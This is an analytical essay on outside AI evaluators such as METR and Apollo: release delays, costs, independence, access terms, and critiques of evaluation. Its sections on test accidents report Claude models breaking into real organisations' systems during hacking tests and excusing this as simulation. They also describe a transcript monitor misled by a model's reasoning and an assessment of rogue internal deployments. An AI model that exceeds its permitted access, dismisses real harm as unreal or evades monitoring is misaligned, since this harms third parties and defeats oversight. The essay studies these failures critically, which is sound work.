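Companies were clearly keeping an earlier if-then commitment in only three of these cases: the level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the High rating for ChatGPT agent and the restrictions on Astra. These commitments led mainly to better safeguards, although some work on Astra also stopped for a while. It took accidents to bring about the two broader halts, in which a developer stopped training its best models altogether for a while. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under standards that it had tightened after the first accident.

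Nobody can fully separate these causes. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as reasons for its slowdown in August. If the incident had not happened a few weeks before the test results, OpenAI might have moved more slowly on security and faster on the release.

Commercial motives are even harder to separate from safety motives. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and both had to deal with a government that had just taken a model from one of them off the market. A well-publicised delay might help a company keep staff, sell shares and deal with the government. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision looks less like publicity than the others, because a newspaper revealed it first.

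A company may also hold back a model because it would sell badly. A coding agent that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. This helps alignment testing, because developers have a reason to act on the results even if they aren't worried about catastrophe. They don't have that commercial reason when a model behaves well for customers but is dangerous in some other way.

### Was the claim true?

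Before June 2026, the only serious evidence that an outside test had ever delayed a model was Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4, and even that advice did not clearly change the release. Some tests had clearly constrained models, but developers had run those tests themselves.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 refuted that claim. A test by an outside company, Amazon, led to the model being withdrawn for 19 days. But nobody had expected external evaluation to work this way. Amazon is not a specialist evaluator, it tested the model after the release, and its result mattered because it reached senior officials who could act on it. The organisations that had spent weeks testing the safeguards before the launch, including two governments, hadn't stopped the release.

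None of the delays in the table clearly began with a test by METR or Apollo. That may be partly because companies don't disclose every delay or its cause. If an evaluator found a problem before a release, the company could take an extra month to fix it without telling anyone. Companies also have more reason to announce a delay that makes them look careful than to say that an outsider caught a mistake. A more informative record would include the release date planned at the time of the outside test, the test result, and the actual release date. Developers could publish this after the release without revealing anything dangerous.

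### What the delays cost

Anthropic suffered the most obvious loss, since it could not sell its newest models for 19 days. The episode shows that a government can impose such a loss, but Anthropic didn't choose it, so it isn't evidence that the company would accept one because of a test.

The best evidence that a developer accepted real expense and delay comes from OpenAI's slowdown in August. The company said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of research jobs were still on hold about a month after the accident. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and OpenAI will keep paying for it after training resumes. These are OpenAI's own figures, but a company wouldn't take on such expenses just for show.

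OpenAI also paused without knowing whether its competitors would. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration, and OpenAI later said that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing. This is some evidence against the argument that no company will slow down alone, but it is weak because the pauses were short and OpenAI released its most capable model so far soon after the first pause.

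Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost less, since its replacement was ready within weeks. The 2025 safeguards took money and effort, but the products stayed on sale. Anthropic also delayed the start of training new advanced models by six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report that InfoCom cites. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any safety incidents, so the delay can't count as a response to them.

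OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total, and the company kept doing other research during the first. Amodei hopes for much longer, an extra year or two.

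## Does evaluation work do harm?

Some critics think evaluation work has sped up AI development. A speedup of even a few weeks would offset any delays of the same length that evaluations caused. Other critics object that tests can hurt outsiders, that good results make companies look more careful than they are, or that testing leaves the public to prove that AI systems are dangerous when developers should have to prove that they are safe.

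### Speeding up development

Barnes raised the worry about acceleration herself in her 2023 talk. If her team showed that a model could run a scam, a start-up might build a product on the same ability. The software and methods her team used to get the best performance from a model might also spread. And she feared that people, whom she called "absurd danger monkeys", would try to raise any published score, even one that measured danger.

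Her main reply was that evaluators do very little of this work compared with AI companies and the many members of the public who experiment with models. If someone was going to discover a dangerous ability, she preferred it to be someone checking for danger. Her team planned to keep its techniques private by default. A board of people less attached to the project would check that its benefits outweighed the risks.

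This answer works fairly well for tools, because ARC's agent program was simple and AI companies had their own reasons to build something better. But keeping more advanced techniques private depends on good security. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key in March and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

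Barnes's reply is weaker against the concern that evaluations give developers targets, because even a tiny group can publish a score that an industry tries to beat. Without METR's time horizon, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have competed on something else, but METR gave them a number that investors watch.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, asked in an online discussion why anyone counts capability benchmarks as safety work. He could see why a company building an AI system to do machine learning research would want a score that showed where to improve, but not what a legislator would do with it. He made an exception for tests about biological weapons, because companies can use those to make their products safer.

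Some people replied to him that rules need thresholds, and that an official who expects AI to remain unimportant may still accept a rule that applies only if a model reaches a certain score. Others said that companies already have private benchmarks, so a public one mostly informs everybody else. One person thought benchmarks could convince sceptics in the tech industry, but conceded that the same scores help AI companies win respect and funding.

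In 2023, Christiano had defended publishing this kind of information. He accepted that it could attract investment in AI, but thought it reduced risk overall because people would otherwise misjudge the models they already had. He also worried less about progress in agents built from language models than about other kinds of progress, because such agents do much of their reasoning in words people can read. And if developers neglected these agents, somebody could improve them very quickly later, when the underlying models were stronger.

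*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) offered Open Philanthropy funding for benchmarks of AI agents and for studies of how language models affect the real world. Ajeya Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits were larger. She was also wary of the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many people can take a risky step, the most optimistic person takes it, even if most of the others would rightly have refused. So before launching the grants, she surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years.

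Thirty of the 47 people asked replied. Eleven thought the funding would be positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, there would have been only 18 opponents. People's first instincts were more divided, with 16 in favour and 11 feeling torn. Habryka leaned positive, but thought it would be bad to pay for something like a $5 million training run that made models better agents. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea. He thought evaluations had a good chance of giving a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they found danger.

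The survey shows that Cotra wasn't overruling most of her colleagues. It says little about how much the grants sped up AI, because people answered before anyone had spent the money, and Cotra had chosen whom to ask. (She is married to Christiano, and barred ARC Evals from applying for that reason.)

Nobody seems to have measured the acceleration, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how much would matter. Suppose that dangerous AI is five years away and that evaluation work speeds up progress by 1%. Dangerous AI then arrives about 18 days sooner. Barnes hoped that evaluations might gain about a year, so a 5% chance of success would make up for the loss:

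5 years × 1% = 0.05 years = 1 year × 5%

A day gained late is probably worth more than a day lost early, because researchers can use it to study much more capable models. But the gains so far are small, and accidents, not test scores, caused OpenAI's two halts in 2026.

### Accidents during tests

One of those accidents, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked through 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The company had missed some records, which contained a fourth case.

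All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude's task was to break into a made-up target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open, and nobody at either company noticed.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the evidence |
|---|---|---|
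| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems, after trying to abandon the task | Thought they were part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
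| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system when it couldn't reach its target | Thought it was in a copy of the internet, then realised it wasn't and stopped |

Only six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, involved one of the first three break-ins. Anthropic had mostly been checking a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the six. Companies run hacking tests many thousands of times, so even behaviour this rare happens regularly.

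A sealed test environment would have prevented these four break-ins, but not a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions on real sites.

Ordinary tests caused milder accidents. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police website flagged the tip as spam. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude models also submitted a real government form, exploited a flaw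 in a university's server and obtained public data without paying for it.

Evaluators can argue in response to this charge that the damage was small and that the companies learned something important from it. These accidents roughly fit the ARC team's old hope of seeing AI systems misbehave while they were still fairly harmless, though this defence gets weaker with each more capable model. Evaluators can't argue that somebody else would have done the damage anyway, because hacking tests run without the safeguards that protect the public, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the break-ins it found.

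Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Anyone who tests an unreleased model's hacking ability without the usual safeguards now has to:

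- keep the test off the internet by default
- check beforehand that the model can't get out
- confirm that the task is possible, since models look for other routes when it isn't
- tell the model which systems it may attack
- watch the test as it happens.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. A model told "You do not have internet access" may reason that whatever it has reached through that connection can't be real.

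In October, after finding the milder accidents, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no sign of agents hacking anyone else.

### Why safer tests may reveal less

Cutting off the internet makes tests safer but less realistic. Anthropic ran into this problem in September, when it simulated the accidents to see how other models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every one of those harmful runs, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how far the results apply to the real world.

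The real accident was more informative. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger hints made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's normal tests before release had not revealed that the model was this reckless. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted way to succeed.

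So the best evidence about how Claude behaves when it can reach real targets came from tests where it should not have been able to reach them, and no responsible evaluator would repeat those tests on purpose. Anthropic still allows internet access in some outside tests if the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. It also now monitors nearly all of its staff's use of AI agents, where the work is real and the model has less reason to think it is being tested. Monitoring can't show what a model would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet, so it complements tests but can't replace them.

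Training may make the problem worse. Many training exercises are simulations, so a model that can't tell whether a situation is real may learn to guess that it isn't. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had sometimes excused reckless behaviour in training on these grounds. This happened in only about 0.025% of training episodes, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell simulations from reality.

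### False reassurance

A company that tests its model for a list of dangers and finds none has learned only about those dangers. But when it announces that experts have tested the model, customers and politicians may conclude that the model is safe. The company gets credit for being careful even if the tests could not have found a problem. Leahy has compared evaluators to the scientists whom tobacco companies used to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. One critic replied that the evidence against cigarettes was far stronger than the evidence for AI risk has ever been. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the milder argument that common methods of testing AI are inadequate and that relying on them increases the danger.

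The accidents make it possible to check some of Anthropic's reassurances against later evidence, and several of them don't hold up well.

In July Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Its main evidence was that Claude had said so. In September it withdrew this interpretation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. It now thought the models had explained away signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

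Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by the research model that stopped when it identified its target as real, though it warned against concluding much from three cases. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original stop had mostly been luck.

Anthropic's monitoring also gave false reassurance. The company's August risk report described a system that reviews transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. When Anthropic tried part of the system on the Mythos 5 break-in, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

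The most troubling case is the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it reached a legitimate obstacle and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, but that did not show that the two versions were equally safe. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says leaving them out was a mistake that probably made the model worse aligned.

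None of this looks much like deliberate safety-washing, because a company that mainly wanted to appear careful probably wouldn't have published the story of the two versions. The tests misled Anthropic's own staff, which is a more basic problem because honesty alone won't fix it.

Other developers have been less forthcoming. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites, incidents OpenAI had chosen not to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Outsiders can't check a company's conclusions against evidence it hasn't disclosed.

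Anthropic's broader conclusions about catastrophe are harder to check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The accidents don't contradict this, since the report covered models from the summer of 2025 and none of the break-ins was close to a catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the estimate was right.

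Anthropic published that report with a review by METR, but an outside review can itself reassure people more than it should. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that their review was fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's own report. Few people who hear that METR has reviewed a risk report will know whether METR's staff spent months inside the company or only read what the company wrote. Outside scrutiny did help in another way, because Anthropic came across the records of its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

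Some people think that even accurate reassurance does harm. One of them argued that powerful people will someday wish they had made AI their top priority years earlier, and that telling them a particular model can't yet cause a catastrophe doesn't help them. The same person suggested that it would be kinder to share mainly the alarming results, but admitted that this was not a solid basis for deciding what to say. Doing so would also make evaluators useless fairly quickly, because officials would learn to ignore them, even when the news was really bad.

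### Who should have to prove what?

Gabriel Alfour, whose earlier attack on conditional pauses also accused companies of safety-washing, published a broader case against evaluations in 2026. He was the writer who claimed that no outside test had ever blocked a model. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a co-founder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His argument about the burden of proof goes roughly like this:

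1. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, although they disagree about how likely this is and how to make AI safe.
2. When experts give such a warning about a technology they don't understand, its developers should have to stop until they can prove that it won't kill everyone.
3. Evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that developers may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.
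4. Evaluators admit that they can't show a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute says its tests aren't meant to do so.
5. Evaluations therefore leave the public to bear the risk of whatever the tests miss.

He adds that evaluations make sense only if a law forces companies to act on them, and that they draw people and money away from getting such a law passed.

The steps about uncertainty are strong, and what Anthropic missed in Mythos 5 supports them. But Barnett and Thiergart also put the burden of proof on developers and would still run the tests, so testing doesn't commit anyone to letting companies continue by default. An evaluator can report that a model failed a dangerous task and add that this isn't enough to justify its release.

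One person who replied to Alfour said the burden was already on the public before any evaluator arrived. Companies may do anything the law doesn't cover, and people who want to stop them have to persuade legislators. The same person disputed that AI was unregulated, citing laws in the European Union, California and New York, and said evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. Another said legislators find it easier to require existing tests than to invent new ones.

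The person who defended the existing laws compared AI with medicines. Americans could once sell almost any drug without showing that it was safe or effective. In 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker laws, Congress required companies to show both before selling a drug.

From 1938, a weaker American law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. This is much closer to the system Alfour dislikes, yet it kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for more evidence, and the company couldn't sell the drug until she was satisfied. A system that lets companies go ahead by default can still prevent a disaster if the evaluator can delay a product,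 a power METR and Apollo don't have.

The comparison is also uncomfortable for evaluators, because it took a disaster to change the law. Alfour (2026) thinks people can bring about legal change by explaining the danger plainly. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, he argues that most politicians have never heard of the risk of extinction, and that AI policy groups worry too much about seeming respectable to tell them. As evidence that evaluators avoid the subject, he reports that a search for "extinction" found no results on the UK institute's website, one on Apollo's and two on METR's. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since METR describes its mission in terms of global catastrophe instead.

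The harm evaluations have done by drawing people away from campaigning depends on whether a strict law would otherwise have passed. If not, then without evaluations the companies would be just as unregulated and the world would know less about their models. Alfour also says that evaluators, who need the companies' cooperation, sometimes have an incentive to side with them against regulation, but he doesn't give an example of one doing so.

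## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it tests?

Alfour is right that evaluators need AI companies' cooperation. This is true even of METR, which takes no money from the companies.

| What an evaluator needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model, without its usual safeguards | The developer |
| Facts about how the developer trains and monitors the model | The developer |
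| Enough time before a decision | The developer, which sets the release date |
| Computing power to run the model | Mostly the developer, which gives METR free use |
| Money for salaries | Donors in METR's case, the government in the UK institute's |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves, who could often work for a developer instead |
| Permission to publish | The developer, through a contract |

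METR uses the free access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could probably pay for access to public models out of its donations, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the company doesn't want to share it.

### "Meaningful oversight"

In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said she wouldn't describe anything METR had done so far as "actually providing meaningful oversight". METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

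METR had already said that people should not think it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described those early tests as informal trials of what an audit might involve. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

Companies could then use this admission as a reason not to have audits. When a critic asked Anthropic to accept strong outside auditing, an employee replied that no outside body could currently do it, and cited METR's disclaimer. The critic answered that METR's problems were confidentiality and poor access, and that Anthropic could fix both. That was a good answer, but better access alone wouldn't have made METR an auditor, because METR had also said that its priority was to develop methods for other auditors to use.

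Barnes also thought companies gave evaluators access at the wrong time. Most outside tests took place just before a public release. By then the company had paid for the training, its staff might already be using the model, and somebody could have stolen it. She wanted companies to test their best existing model before starting a bigger training run, and again partway through.

She even suggested that delaying a release could be harmful. A company can withdraw a model from sale if it has kept the weights private, but outside experts can't warn anyone about a model they have never used. This makes access to models inside the company more important to an evaluator than a few weeks with a model that is about to go on sale.

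### Why talking to the model isn't enough

An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a serious audit, for several reasons:

- A model can receive so many possible prompts that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a rare failure.
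- Testers can't study the parts of a system separately. If it refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. A thief who stole the weights wouldn't have to use the filter.
- A developer that knows the tests can train the model to give the right answers without fixing the underlying problem.

"White-box" access lets testers see a model's weights and internal activity, and train the model further. They can then search for hidden abilities by fine-tuning, and calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the safeguards. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. With this information, an auditor can trace a problem to a particular decision, or look for dangers the developer didn't test for.

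Developers worry that deeper access to their models would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room under a legal agreement. They also point out that companies have lobbied against such access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than looking at its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

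Several of the people who wrote the paper worked at Apollo Research, which had an obvious interest in better access. But METR's study of research speed at Anthropic supports the paper's conclusion. Anthropic had published an estimate that its models' benchmark scores were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up.

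### The charge that evaluators are dependent

Alfour complains that companies decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they have to keep secret. He says insiders have told him that they can't criticise the companies publicly without losing access. He doesn't name the insiders, so outsiders can't check this. He also objects that evaluators display the companies as "partners" and treat the number of partners as a sign of success.

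His other complaint is that evaluators have personal ties to the AI companies. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Christiano, who became head of safety at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI and once shared a house with Amodei.

Alfour thinks such ties matter even if everyone is honest. Evaluators with the same background as developers may worry about the same dangers and miss the same ones. They will want to seem reasonable to any friends who work at the companies. Those who might want a job at a company later have a reason not to offend it.

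One person replied that financial regulators also hire from the banks they regulate, because few other people understand banking well enough. This person thought critics should judge evaluators by what they do, since people can share a house and still disagree. Alfour answered that people hide bad conduct, so outsiders also have to use evidence that is weaker but harder to fake. Another reader thought that sharing a house nine years earlier was very weak evidence. A third thought the whole field was one social circle, and that a competent group of evaluators from outside it would be very valuable.

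An evaluator's associations are a good reason to look at it more closely, but its conduct is better evidence when outsiders can see it. Some of that visible conduct is reassuring. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the companies were being "extremely irresponsible" by the standard of what a well-informed humanity would endorse, though she added that many good people worked there. METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account.

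But outsiders can judge an evaluator's conduct only if the evaluator is free to publish. If a company can suppress an evaluator's criticism, the evaluator will look timid even if it isn't, and outsiders won't know how serious the criticism was. The terms of the contract therefore matter more than whether people at the two organizations used to live together.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

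METR's terms have varied a lot from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What companies shared | What they could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Versions of the models | All of METR's findings |
| Review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | The full report, internal documents and interviews | Parts of the evidence, including written answers to METR's checklist |
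| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Their best internal models and other non-public information | Any non-public fact about themselves |
| Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model before release and some internal test results | Any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions |
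| Team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |

The terms have improved overall, but not steadily. OpenAI took part in the Frontier Risk Report without the right to approve it, but a few months later it kept the right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to criticise its first sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument relied on, then followed up with written questions and interviews. Among other things, it asked whether any employee had blown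 the whistle about the report.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be too confident that it would notice misaligned reasoning, since Opus 4 might not need to write down simple misaligned thoughts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR's questions also helped Anthropic discover a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR didn't need any power over the company to help in this way.

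METR also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions, and found that on balance it did. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, assesses the reasons for five redactions, four of which Anthropic made to protect intellectual property. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they can read METR's opinion of Anthropic's reasons for removing it.

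In 2025, METR acknowledged a serious weakness in reviews like these. It had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. One reader thought the process could give a fairly accurate picture while risks were low, but feared that a company under more pressure might choose a biased reviewer.

### Four companies in one report

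For its next big project, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

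Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR did not tie the assessment to any product launch, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. This arrangement is much closer to what Barnes had wanted than a test just before release.

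METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response, but the companies couldn't veto the report.

The companies in METR's pilot could, however, leave without the public knowing, at any time before they approved the release of their information. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, and the three found to have serious problems leave. The public then sees only seven companies, none with serious problems. There is no sign that any company left the pilot, but under its terms, readers couldn't have known if one had.

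METR disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. That need was one reason it offered them a silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Most of these choices are defensible individually, and METR stands by its conclusions. A careful author should leave out weak claims anyway. But comparisons help customers and legislators see which company is least careful, and they are what a company with a poor record would most like to avoid. One reader of the report concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

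This is better evidence for Alfour's charge than a list of former employers, and METR published it voluntarily. But it supports a narrower charge than his, because although METR softened some details to keep its access, it still told the public that four of the largest AI developers might be unable to prevent a small rogue deployment.

### How much METR could show about Anthropic

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its October review, of the section on misalignment, was fairly light and based on Anthropic's own text. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Its review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, the same day as its much deeper study of research speed.

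For the deeper study, METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, including some of the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

METR's judgement is harder to rely on when METR is unsure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

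Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

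The second reason is a good one, and it makes the problem harder to solve. The facts that would best show whether AI research is getting dangerously fast would often speed it up further if published. Anthropic would also want to hide these facts for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell why it made a particular redaction. A second independent group could read the same evidence and say whether it agreed with METR, without publishing any of the secrets.

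### Six desks at Anthropic

The employee-like access Amodei promised in September 2026 would include desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work on these terms. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

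Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, where it can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

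The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in the agreed categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can check the team's conclusions as a result.

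These terms are much better than the ones METR had in 2023, but they are largely untested because the November study began before this arrangement and was separate from it. The first real test will come when the team wants to publish something Anthropic would rather keep quiet, and the result will depend partly on how narrow the categories are.

Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs four things: expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. Independence means that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money or operations. METR easily meets the condition about money, but its staff work in Anthropic's offices and on its laptops, so it is less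 clear that METR's operations don't depend on Anthropic.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic can't veto what METR writes, however. Governments have begun to ask for outside auditors, but whether a company can still choose its own depends on the rules.

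### Finding the people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that the team was too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents, and thinks Anthropic should admit more evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who runs another security company, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

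Krell's objection is fair if anyone treats the result as a full audit. Six people can still do a lot if they choose a few important questions, as METR did when it studied research speed.

METR may find it hard to supply many more. It competes for staff with the companies it evaluates, and Anthropic has attracted far more experienced safety researchers than METR. METR has also struggled to find skilled people to do its timed tasks. Barnes said none of the firms that supply such people to AI developers had been willing to work with METR. She thought it might be too small a customer.

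More money helps with salaries, but the rule against owning shares could make recruitment harder. A researcher who leaves an AI company for an evaluator may have to sell shares that are still rising in value. If METR hires experienced people from the companies, it also becomes more open to the criticism that everyone in the field knows each other. Evaluators could reduce this problem by training people from other fields, such as accident investigation or financial auditing, though these recruits would need time to learn how AI companies work.

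### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on the employees who talk to it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one of the firings involved contact with METR.

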